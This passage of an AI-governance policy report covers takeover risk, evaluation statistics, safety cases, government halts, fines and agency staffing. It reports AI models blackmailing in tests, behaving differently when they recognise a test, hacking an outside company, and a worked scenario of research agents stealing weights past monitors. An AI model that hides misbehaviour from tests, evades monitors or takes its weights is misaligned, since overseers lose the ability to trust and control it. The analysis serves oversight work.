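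A company can list which systems its agents may use, but a model with Astra's hacking ability might also get into others. Examiners should therefore keep two lists, one of the access the company has granted and one of the access the model could probably gain for itself.

### Who could direct it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for worrying about people using AI to take over. Anyone trying to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, the plotters no longer need those people.

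They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only the leader. A developer's chief executive, or a few employees, might secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Such a model could pass this loyalty on to its successors if it helped train them. Finally, a small group might keep the strongest systems to itself and gain a large lead in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion.

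Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power applies here too. A chief executive with a highly capable model still has no army, and a government that gives AI control of its army does so through budgets and contracts that other people can see. The danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes also depends on systems that can replace large numbers of people, which today's models cannot do in most physical work. However, a plot that relied mainly on hacking and political manipulation would need much less of this capability.

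Examiners can partly test whether a model would help with a takeover by sending it the same unlawful request in the names of a junior engineer, the chief executive and a government minister. If it refuses the engineer 98% of the time but the chief executive only 60%, it defers to rank in a way that would help a plotter. A secret loyalty is harder to find. The teams that uncovered a hidden aim in Anthropic's auditing experiment had extensive access and knew there was something to find.

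### What clean tests can establish

If a system misbehaves with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if examiners see no misbehaviour in n trials, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The 0.1% limit given earlier for 3,000 clean tests comes from this formula. To show that the rate is below one in a million, examiners would need 3 million clean tests.

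This is very expensive when tests are long. If each trial cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 3,000 trials would cost about $504,000 and 3 million would cost $504 million. Showing that a dangerous ability exists is far cheaper, because 12 successes in 12 runs are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions.

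The 3/n rule also assumes that each trial adds new information. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and words each one 30 ways, the 3,000 results may provide little more information than 100 independent trials, which would raise the limit to about 3%. The trials must also resemble real use. A model that behaves well in 3,000 programming exercises might behave differently when it has a company credit card and works unsupervised for a week.

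### When a model recognises a test

The rule fails more seriously if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92.

Models can behave very differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Runs that looked more realistic may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference. Later that year, Anthropic tested causation more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing activity inside the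 model that its researchers associated with recognising tests. In some cases, misbehaviour increased.

Models' ability to recognize tests still complicated assessments in 2026. In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that this awareness might be more common than the company believed. Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones, as in the 2026 incidents when Claude treated real companies as part of a simulation. In December, AISI reported that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers.

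Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Examiners can then learn about its behaviour in real use only from the other 300, so the upper limit they can put on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, they can't put any limit on that rate.

Logs of real work avoid some of this, because the model is doing its actual job. If reviewers who would notice half of all failures check a million logged tasks and find none, the failure rate is probably below six in a million. But the logs exist only once staff start using the model, so a company should begin with limited internal use and expand it as evidence accumulates.

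### Safety cases

A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must explain why its platform is safe, because officials cannot write detailed rules for every design.

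*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even without those controls. For very advanced systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

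*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at such a case, and concluded that the risk from the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible." By August 2026, Anthropic had divided its argument about misalignment into eight claims. These included that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knew about, and that it had considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

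Examiners challenge a safety case by looking for cited evidence that does not support its claim, dangers the developer left out, and safeguards that could all fail for the same reason. METR did some of this in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and crude to be strong evidence about the risk, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

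Safety cases can also become paperwork that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." Engineers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record, and the safety case missed the hazard that caused the fire. An agency can guard against this by paying a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe.

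### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to run a new model as 500 research agents for 90 days. If each agent performs 40 tasks a day, together they will perform 1.8 million tasks. The developer claims that no agent will copy the model's weights out of the company, and that no single person can order one to do so.

| Developer's claim | Its evidence | What the examiners find |
|---|---|---|
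| The model almost never tries to take the weights | No attempts in 3,000 tests | The true rate could be as high as 0.1%, or higher if it recognised the tests |
| Monitoring stops 95% of attempts | It stopped 190 of 200 that staff staged | It stopped only 140 of 200 staged by an outside team |
| Only 1% of tasks give access to the weights | The list of permissions | The model is good enough at hacking to gain access during other tasks |
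| Nobody can direct the agents alone | Two people must approve new instructions | Four executives can bypass the rule |

The developer's figures imply that the model might try to take the weights up to 1,800 times. If 1% of those attempts came during tasks that gave it access to the weights, and monitoring missed 5% of them, fewer than one would succeed. The outside team's result implies that monitoring would miss 30%, which would raise the number of successful attempts to about five. If the model could also hack its way to the weights from any task, that number would rise to 540.

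These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. The multiplication also assumes that the parts are unrelated. Even so, the evidence allows for 540 successful thefts, so it can't support a claim that there will be none.

The developer could improve its case by moving the weights to machines that have no connection to the agents. Inspectors can verify that there is no connection without knowing anything about the model's motives. The developer could also begin with 20 agents for two weeks. They would perform 11,200 tasks, few enough for reviewers to check every one. Neither change closes the four executives' bypass, so the developer would still have to close it before it could defend its last claim.

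### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 20 review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the closest example so far of the judgement an agency would make. The 186-page report covered the company's models as of mid-July, including an unreleased one that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. According to a security blog's post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

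For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and did not have the broader access that Anthropic later promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to only minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

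METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Clymer's terms, METR accepted the argument from inability but was not convinced by the arguments that controls would work or that the models would behave well.

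Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the company had left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could agree with Anthropic's rating while trusting the wrong safeguard.

The public version also disclosed some serious lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. OpenAI's experiment showed that such pressure can make it less reassuring to find no bad plans in that reasoning.

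In November, after its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR published a separate review of the risks from automated research. Here too, Anthropic's private report was less reassuring than its public statement. The company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." This was defensible, but it hid how close to two the speed-up might be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought a ​higher figure was plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

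An agency would need more than METR had in October. Three people reading a company's own account can find weak arguments, but they are unlikely to discover an incident the company left out. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is also too small and too close to the industry to be a real check, noting that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This is a fair objection to using METR as a substitute for a regulator, but it does less to discredit this review, in which METR criticised the company's evidence even though the company could have blocked publication.

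### Is a rough judgement worth making?

METR's doubts support the view that nobody can yet judge takeover risk reliably. There have been no AI takeovers to learn from, models may recognise the tests, and the developer supplies most of the evidence. An official rating of "low" could then do harm, because directors, investors and ministers would treat it as permission to go ahead. The Nimrod's safety case gave people similar false confidence.

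The opposing argument is that somebody will make the judgement anyway. A company that starts using a model internally has decided that the risk is acceptable, even if it never writes the decision down. An agency that declined to judge until the science improved would leave the decision to the people with the most to gain from going ahead. A rough examination can also find specific faults, such as the one involving the four executives in the example, without settling the overall probability.

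The second argument is stronger, as long as officials do not present a rough judgement as a guarantee of safety. They should say which argument their conclusion depends on and what would change it. "Low, because the model cannot yet break into a hardened network" is much more useful than "low", because everyone then knows to reassess the risk when a model solves something like Zero Energy. Two teams should also estimate the risk separately. If one says 0.1% and the other 5%, the agency should publish both figures rather than an average that neither team believes.

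Officials can test their judgment on smaller predictions, since they can't check a takeover forecast until it is too late. Before each examination, they could write down the chance that the model will pass particular tests. If models pass half of the tests that officials gave them a 10% chance of passing, the officials are underestimating the models, and their estimates of larger dangers are probably also too low.

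### Warning signs of AGI

These predictions can also help officials notice the approach of AGI. A high score in one field would not be enough, because a model can be superb at programming and poor at most other work. Several kinds of evidence would be more telling:

- AI systems complete projects that would take skilled people a month, in several unrelated fields, and people rarely have to rescue them.
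- A developer's research continues at nearly the same pace when most of its researchers are on holiday.
- Models improve faster even though the company is not adding chips or staff any faster than before.
- New tests in many fields, which their designers expected to last for years, fall on first use.
- A developer stops hiring for most kinds of desk work while its plans grow more ambitious.

Each sign has innocent explanations. A company may stop hiring because it is short of money, and a model may pass a new test because the test resembles its training. Officials should take the signs more seriously when several appear together, especially if the developer's own forecasts were too low.

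The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is a partial example of the third sign. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Taken literally, this means progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and well-defined tasks are only part of what people do at work.

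The agency should decide in advance which results would count as warnings, because people get used to new abilities quickly. If officials had written down in April 2026 how long they expected a range as hard as Zero Energy to remain unsolved, they would know how far they had misjudged the pace of progress.

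## Ordering corrections and halts

When examiners find a fault, the agency has to decide how forcefully to respond. A badly kept log may need only a phone call, but if agents are copying a model's weights to an outside server, officials have to stop them within hours. Most cases fall between these two. If the law lets officials only request a correction by letter or order a complete shutdown, they will usually choose the letter.

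### A ladder of responses

The table shows one way to arrange the agency's options. The time limits are suggestions.

| Response | Evidence needed | Who decides | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A reasonable concern | The inspection team | Same day | To the team's manager |
| Written finding with a deadline | A documented fault | A senior supervisor | 10 days | To the agency's head |
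| Public notice | A confirmed fault that the company has not fixed, or that others need to know about | The agency's head | 5 days after telling the company | To a judge, before publication |
| Fine | Proof that the company more likely than not broke a rule | A court, at the agency's request | Months or years | To a higher court |
| Limits on internal use | A specific weakness in how the company controls the model | The agency's head | 24 hours in an emergency, otherwise 10 days | To an outside panel, which rules in 5 days, then a court |
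| Delay of release | A failed test, or a safety case with a serious gap | The agency's head | Before the planned release | The same |
| Pause in training | Signs that the run itself is unsafe, such as abilities far above the forecast | The agency's head and a second senior official | 48 hours | The same, and the pause ends after 14 days unless a judge extends it |
| Seizure or shutdown | Severe harm under way or close, which milder steps would not stop | A judge, or the agency's head if there is no time | Hours | A court hearing within 5 days |

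Officials do not have to go through these steps one at a time. In the earlier example, a developer wanted to run 500 research agents while four executives could bypass its two-person rule. The agency could give the company 14 days to close the bypass and let it run only 20 agents in the meantime. Officials would not have to prove that the executives were planning any misconduct.

A developer can save a paused training run and resume it later, but the pause is expensive. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier costs about $4.8 million a day at $2 a chip-hour, so a 14-day pause would waste $67 million of computing if the company found no other use for the chips. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the pause would certainly prevent it, the pause would be worth its price if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.07%. Nobody can show that the chance is lower than that for any frontier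 model, so officials could pause every run on this reasoning alone. The law should therefore also require a specific fact that a judge can check, such as a monitor's failure to detect 30% of staged thefts.

Delaying a release leaves the company's staff as the model's only users. Whenever the agency delays a release because of what the model can do, it should therefore decide at the same time whether to limit internal use.

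A shutdown should leave the weights and logs intact for investigators. Seizure needs explicit authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. Seizing the weights would also give officials a powerful model of their own. It would be safer to leave the weights encrypted where they are and divide the key between the company and a court.

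### Silicon Valley Bank and the cost of waiting

Supervisors can stay on the lower steps for a long time. At Silicon Valley Bank they had 31 open findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review of April 2023. The review described a culture in which staff kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement among themselves while the bank's weaknesses grew. In 2022 they began drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to repair its risk management, but the bank failed before they delivered it. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of March 10.

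The supervisors' caution is easier to criticise in hindsight. Most banks with open findings never fail, and an examiner who treated every finding as an emergency would lose the cooperation of the bank's staff. But the number of findings at this bank was a warning that its managers were not in control.

An AI agency could escalate overdue findings automatically. A finding that passed its deadline would move up a step unless a named official signed a written reason for waiting, and the case of any company with more than ten overdue findings would go to the agency's head for review. This creates a temptation to close findings too early, so a separate team should retest a sample of the closed ones. If two out of five supposedly repaired faults are still there, the agency's figures on how quickly companies fix faults mean very little.

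### What the US government did in 2026

The first time the US government halted a commercial AI model, it skipped almost all the steps between a request and a worldwide restriction. President Trump had signed an executive order in early June asking developers to offer their most capable models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before release. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

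On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied everywhere, even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

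The alarm began when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an administration official told Axios the government had earlier pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined.

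According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but officials could have checked that last claim in an afternoon by giving the same code to several rival models.

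The legal basis was shaky too. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce the power to control remote access. Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

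Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On June 30, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. An agency with a graduated set of orders could have put the same three conditions in a written finding without first cutting off every customer.

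In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but said the arrangement should not become the norm, because it kept the model from people who defend computer systems.

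Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models from both developers (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration gives approvals. A developer that wants to appeal therefore has no order to show a judge.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had finished a testing framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the system "de facto" licensing.

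As protection against takeover, these measures targeted the wrong people, because they controlled which outsiders could use a model. The June letter, as Mayer Brown describes it, did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos 5 internally or training its successor.

### The kill switch bill

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had hacked Hugging Face. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so its authors had probably written it before they heard about the hack, though news reports linked the two.

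The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It also suggests milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The last option matters if hospitals or power companies depend on the model.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then verify by audit or inspection. Covered incidents include cases where nobody was hurt, such as a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. This list is much better than California's,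 which did not cover the Hugging Face hack because nobody died.

But the bill might not have covered it either. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested. A government lawyer could reply that the test was over once the models reached a real company's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a respectable argument that the exclusion still applied. Congress could fix this by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a model affects a system outside the test.

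Other gaps would matter more in a takeover. The bill covers companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it probably would not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff. The required controls stop a model from running, but the requirement does not mention training. The Secretary may act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", which is too late if the first incident is the theft of the weights.

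### When officials miss a deadline

OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules would require government evaluation of the most capable models before they go on sale. The evaluators could recommend changes but not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the evaluators were most overloaded. It accepts that avoiding a single government censor is valuable, but points out that holding a developer liable after a catastrophe does not undo the damage.

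If one team could finish 12 reviews a year and developers submitted 20 models, eight would go on sale unreviewed. A company with a doubtful model would then have an incentive to submit it in the busiest month.

From 1938 to 1962, a new medicine could go on sale in the United States 60 days after its maker applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration acted to stop it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the 1960 application for thalidomide, repeatedly declared it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still blocking the drug when doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. The rule did no harm in that case only because Kelsey had stubbornly worked around it, and in 1962 Congress replaced it with a requirement that the agency approve new drugs before sale.

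The kill switch bill has the opposite rule. A company may ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. That at least ends the wait, and the company can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But officials can deny a petition by ignoring it, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

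Aviation law has a better version of this process, in which a separate body reviews the objection. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's licence in an emergency, the pilot also has 48 hours to object and gets an answer within five days. That answer comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, which can lift the suspension while the case continues.

If the agency misses a deadline to decide, the default should depend on which mistake would be harder to reverse. For a small update to a model that officials already know, a missed deadline can reasonably count as approval. For a model more capable than any before it, a missed deadline should extend the wait by perhaps 15 days, much as the Institute for Security and Technology suggests, and the agency should have to report the delay to Congress. An emergency pause should end after 14 days unless a judge renews it,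 because the company is already losing money and officials have already made their accusation. A federal court's restraining order can last about that long if the judge has not heard the other side.

### Fines after *SEC v. Jarkesy*

The Securities and Exchange Commission accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. One of its own administrative judges heard the case, and the commission imposed a $300,000 penalty. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had been entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials for the kinds of claim that English common-law courts once heard, and the majority thought that a fraud claim seeking a penalty meant to punish was similar enough to those claims.

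The Court left standing *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed workplace safety officials to fine employers without a jury, so agencies can still impose some fines themselves. If an AI agency fined a developer for lying about its safety tests, the fine would closely resemble the SEC's in *Jarkesy*, while a fine for filing late would be closer to those in *Atlas Roofing*. Nobody can be sure how judges would classify a fine for ignoring a halt, so it is risky for the kill switch bill to let the Secretary impose up to $20 million a day for this after an internal hearing.

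The safe course is for the agency to sue in federal court whenever it wants a large fine. That could take years, so fines can deter future violations but do little to stop one already under way. *Jarkesy* concerned monetary penalties, and it does not prevent an agency from ordering a halt first and defending the order in court afterwards. It also does not affect New York's fines, because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states.

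A fine also has to be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a company gains $50 million by releasing a model a month early and has a 20% chance of getting caught.

| Penalty | Amount if caught | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| 3% of turnover, for a laboratory with $100 million in revenue | $3 million | $0.6 million |
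| Loss of the whole gain | $50 million | $10 million |
| $2 million a day for 30 days, the kill switch bill's ordinary maximum | $60 million | $12 million |
| 3% of turnover, for a company with $10 billion in revenue | $300 million | $60 million |

Only the last penalty costs the company more on average than the $50 million it gains. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to make the early release unprofitable, and 3% of turnover exceeds that only when turnover is above about $8.3 billion. The European Union's formula, a percentage of turnover, therefore deters only the largest companies. A better maximum would be the greater of 3% of turnover and some multiple of what the company gained or spent on the model.

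Better inspection also helps, because a fine of $62.5 million would be enough if the chance of getting caught rose to 80%. This calculation leaves out lost customers and the fear of personal penalties, which probably deter executives more than the company's fine does. It also leaves out the possibility that a month's lead in AI research is worth far more than $50 million.

### Halting a model for the wrong reasons

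A president could use halts to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to give a friendly company time to catch up. The events of June 2026 raised this concern in practice. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that some observers therefore suspected the government of targeting the company, and that officials had not explained why they singled out its models. No public evidence proves that the officials had political motives, but outsiders cannot rule this out because the officials published neither the order nor their reasons.

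Commercial abuse can be harder to notice. Amazon, whose researcher raised the alarm, has invested heavily in Anthropic but also sells its own models. Officials who approve customers one by one can give one bank or defence contractor a better tool than its competitors. Secret rules favour companies that have read them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

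The government halted two models in June without any statute written for the purpose, and a future president could do it again, even if critics conclude that nobody should have that power. A statute can narrow the power only if it provides the only way to order a halt. If Congress created a careful procedure but left the export-control letter available, officials in a hurry would use the letter. The law should therefore let the government restrict a model's use inside the United States only under the new procedure.

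Several safeguards would make abuse harder. Just Security suggested that Commerce explain the threat, what steps would end it, and whether other models were likely to pose the same threat. Such an explanation would be a good minimum for every order, with any classified details in a sealed annex for the judge. Even while protesting, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

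The agency should also have to run the same test on comparable models before restricting one or, in an emergency, within three days of restricting it. If four models fail and the agency halts only one, it would have to give a reason that a court could examine. Officials should record every contact from the White House, members of Congress and rival companies about a pending order. They should not be allowed to demand unrelated concessions, such as a discount on a government contract, in return for lifting a halt.

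An agency under political control can do as much harm by leaving a favoured company alone, and no company will appeal against that. An inspector general could check for such favouritism by taking ten similar faults from the past year, removing the companies' names, and asking retired examiners what they would have done about each. If they would have limited internal use in six cases and the agency did so in only two, the inspector general should find out whether the other four models belong to favoured companies.

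## Staffing, funding and protecting the agency

An agency can order corrections only if its staff can find the faults. At the end of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute has more people who can find them than any other government body, but it has no legal power over developers. The bodies that do have such power are short of staff.

### What the existing bodies have

| Body | Staff | Money | Power over developers |
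|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year | None, so it relies on agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units | €46.5 million in initial funding | Can demand access and impose fines |
| CAISI (US) | A small team with no permanent director | $10 million to $15 million a year | None of its own |
| DIGIT (New York) | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Fees from large developers | Can require registration and reports |

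AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the British science department that runs it (DSIT, 2026).

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. The White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding to $27 million for 2027, and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) notes that the increase would support 34 new AI posts. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

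CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

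A statute would make CAISI's position more secure. In June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also calls for legally protecting the centre's mission "against political turnover."

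The EU AI Office has strong powers but has been slow to hire. In May 2025 it planned to grow from 100 to 140 people by the end of the year (Euronews, 2025), and that autumn it was aiming for about 160. In June 2026 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had "more than 140" staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

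The office's two enforcement units had 71 people in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. About 40 more may join in 2027 if the budget allows, which would bring the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the units need at least 200. According to a European Parliament summary, the July amendments to the AI Act require the Commission to give the office "adequate" resources, but the summary gives no number.

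The AI Office's new recruits would get one-year contracts that the European Commission can extend to a total of six years, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). After six years of learning how a developer works, an inspector would have to leave this kind of post, and the developer would be an obvious next employer.

New York is building its AI office almost from scratch. Governor Hochul proposed the office in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). Spangler reported that its first full-time employee, hired eight months later, was deputy director Marc Gilman, who previously ran compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake.

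### Competing with AI companies for staff

In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily get pay packages worth more than $1 million, at least eight times the top of that range. AISI's advertisements that year mostly offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000.

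The record of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a government can hire good people without matching company pay. AISI calls itself "a startup in government" and offers recruits computing resources and early access to the best models. It accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, hires only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Its hiring takes months, and Transformer reported that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025.

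An American agency could offer its staff the authority to make binding decisions, which AISI can't, and Wills thinks this would attract talented people. Congress should also let the agency set its own salaries, as it has let the bank regulators do since 1989. A salary of $300,000 would still be less than a third of what a company might pay, but more engineers could afford to accept it.

### A staffing plan

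The figures in this plan are illustrative. If the agency supervises five developers and assigns each a team of 15 to 20 people, the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at the biggest banks, it needs 75 to 100 examiners. A shared technical group of about 50 would support them.

| Group | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Five company teams | 100 | Reading logs and filings, interviewing staff, visiting |
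| Model testing | 18 | Building tests and running them on every developer's models |
| Security | 10 | Checking how developers protect weights, and protecting the agency |
| Chips, cloud and finance | 8 | Finding developers who have not registered |
| Law and investigations | 8 | Warrants, orders and court cases |
| Internal review | 6 | Repeating examinations and challenging their conclusions |

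A staff of 150 would cost $60 million a year at $400,000 per person, including pensions, offices and security clearances. The White House's 2027 request for CAISI comes to about $472,000 per new post, although that money must also pay for computing and contracts.

A team of 20 examiners, like the one at JPMorgan, may be larger than an AI developer needs. JPMorgan had about 241,000 employees in 2014, so the team had one examiner for every 12,000. The same team at an AI developer with 5,000 employees would have one for every 250. But AI agents may do more of the developer's work than its employees do, and its systems change faster than a bank's. The agency could start with eight people for each developer, or 90 in all, and expand the teams that fall behind.

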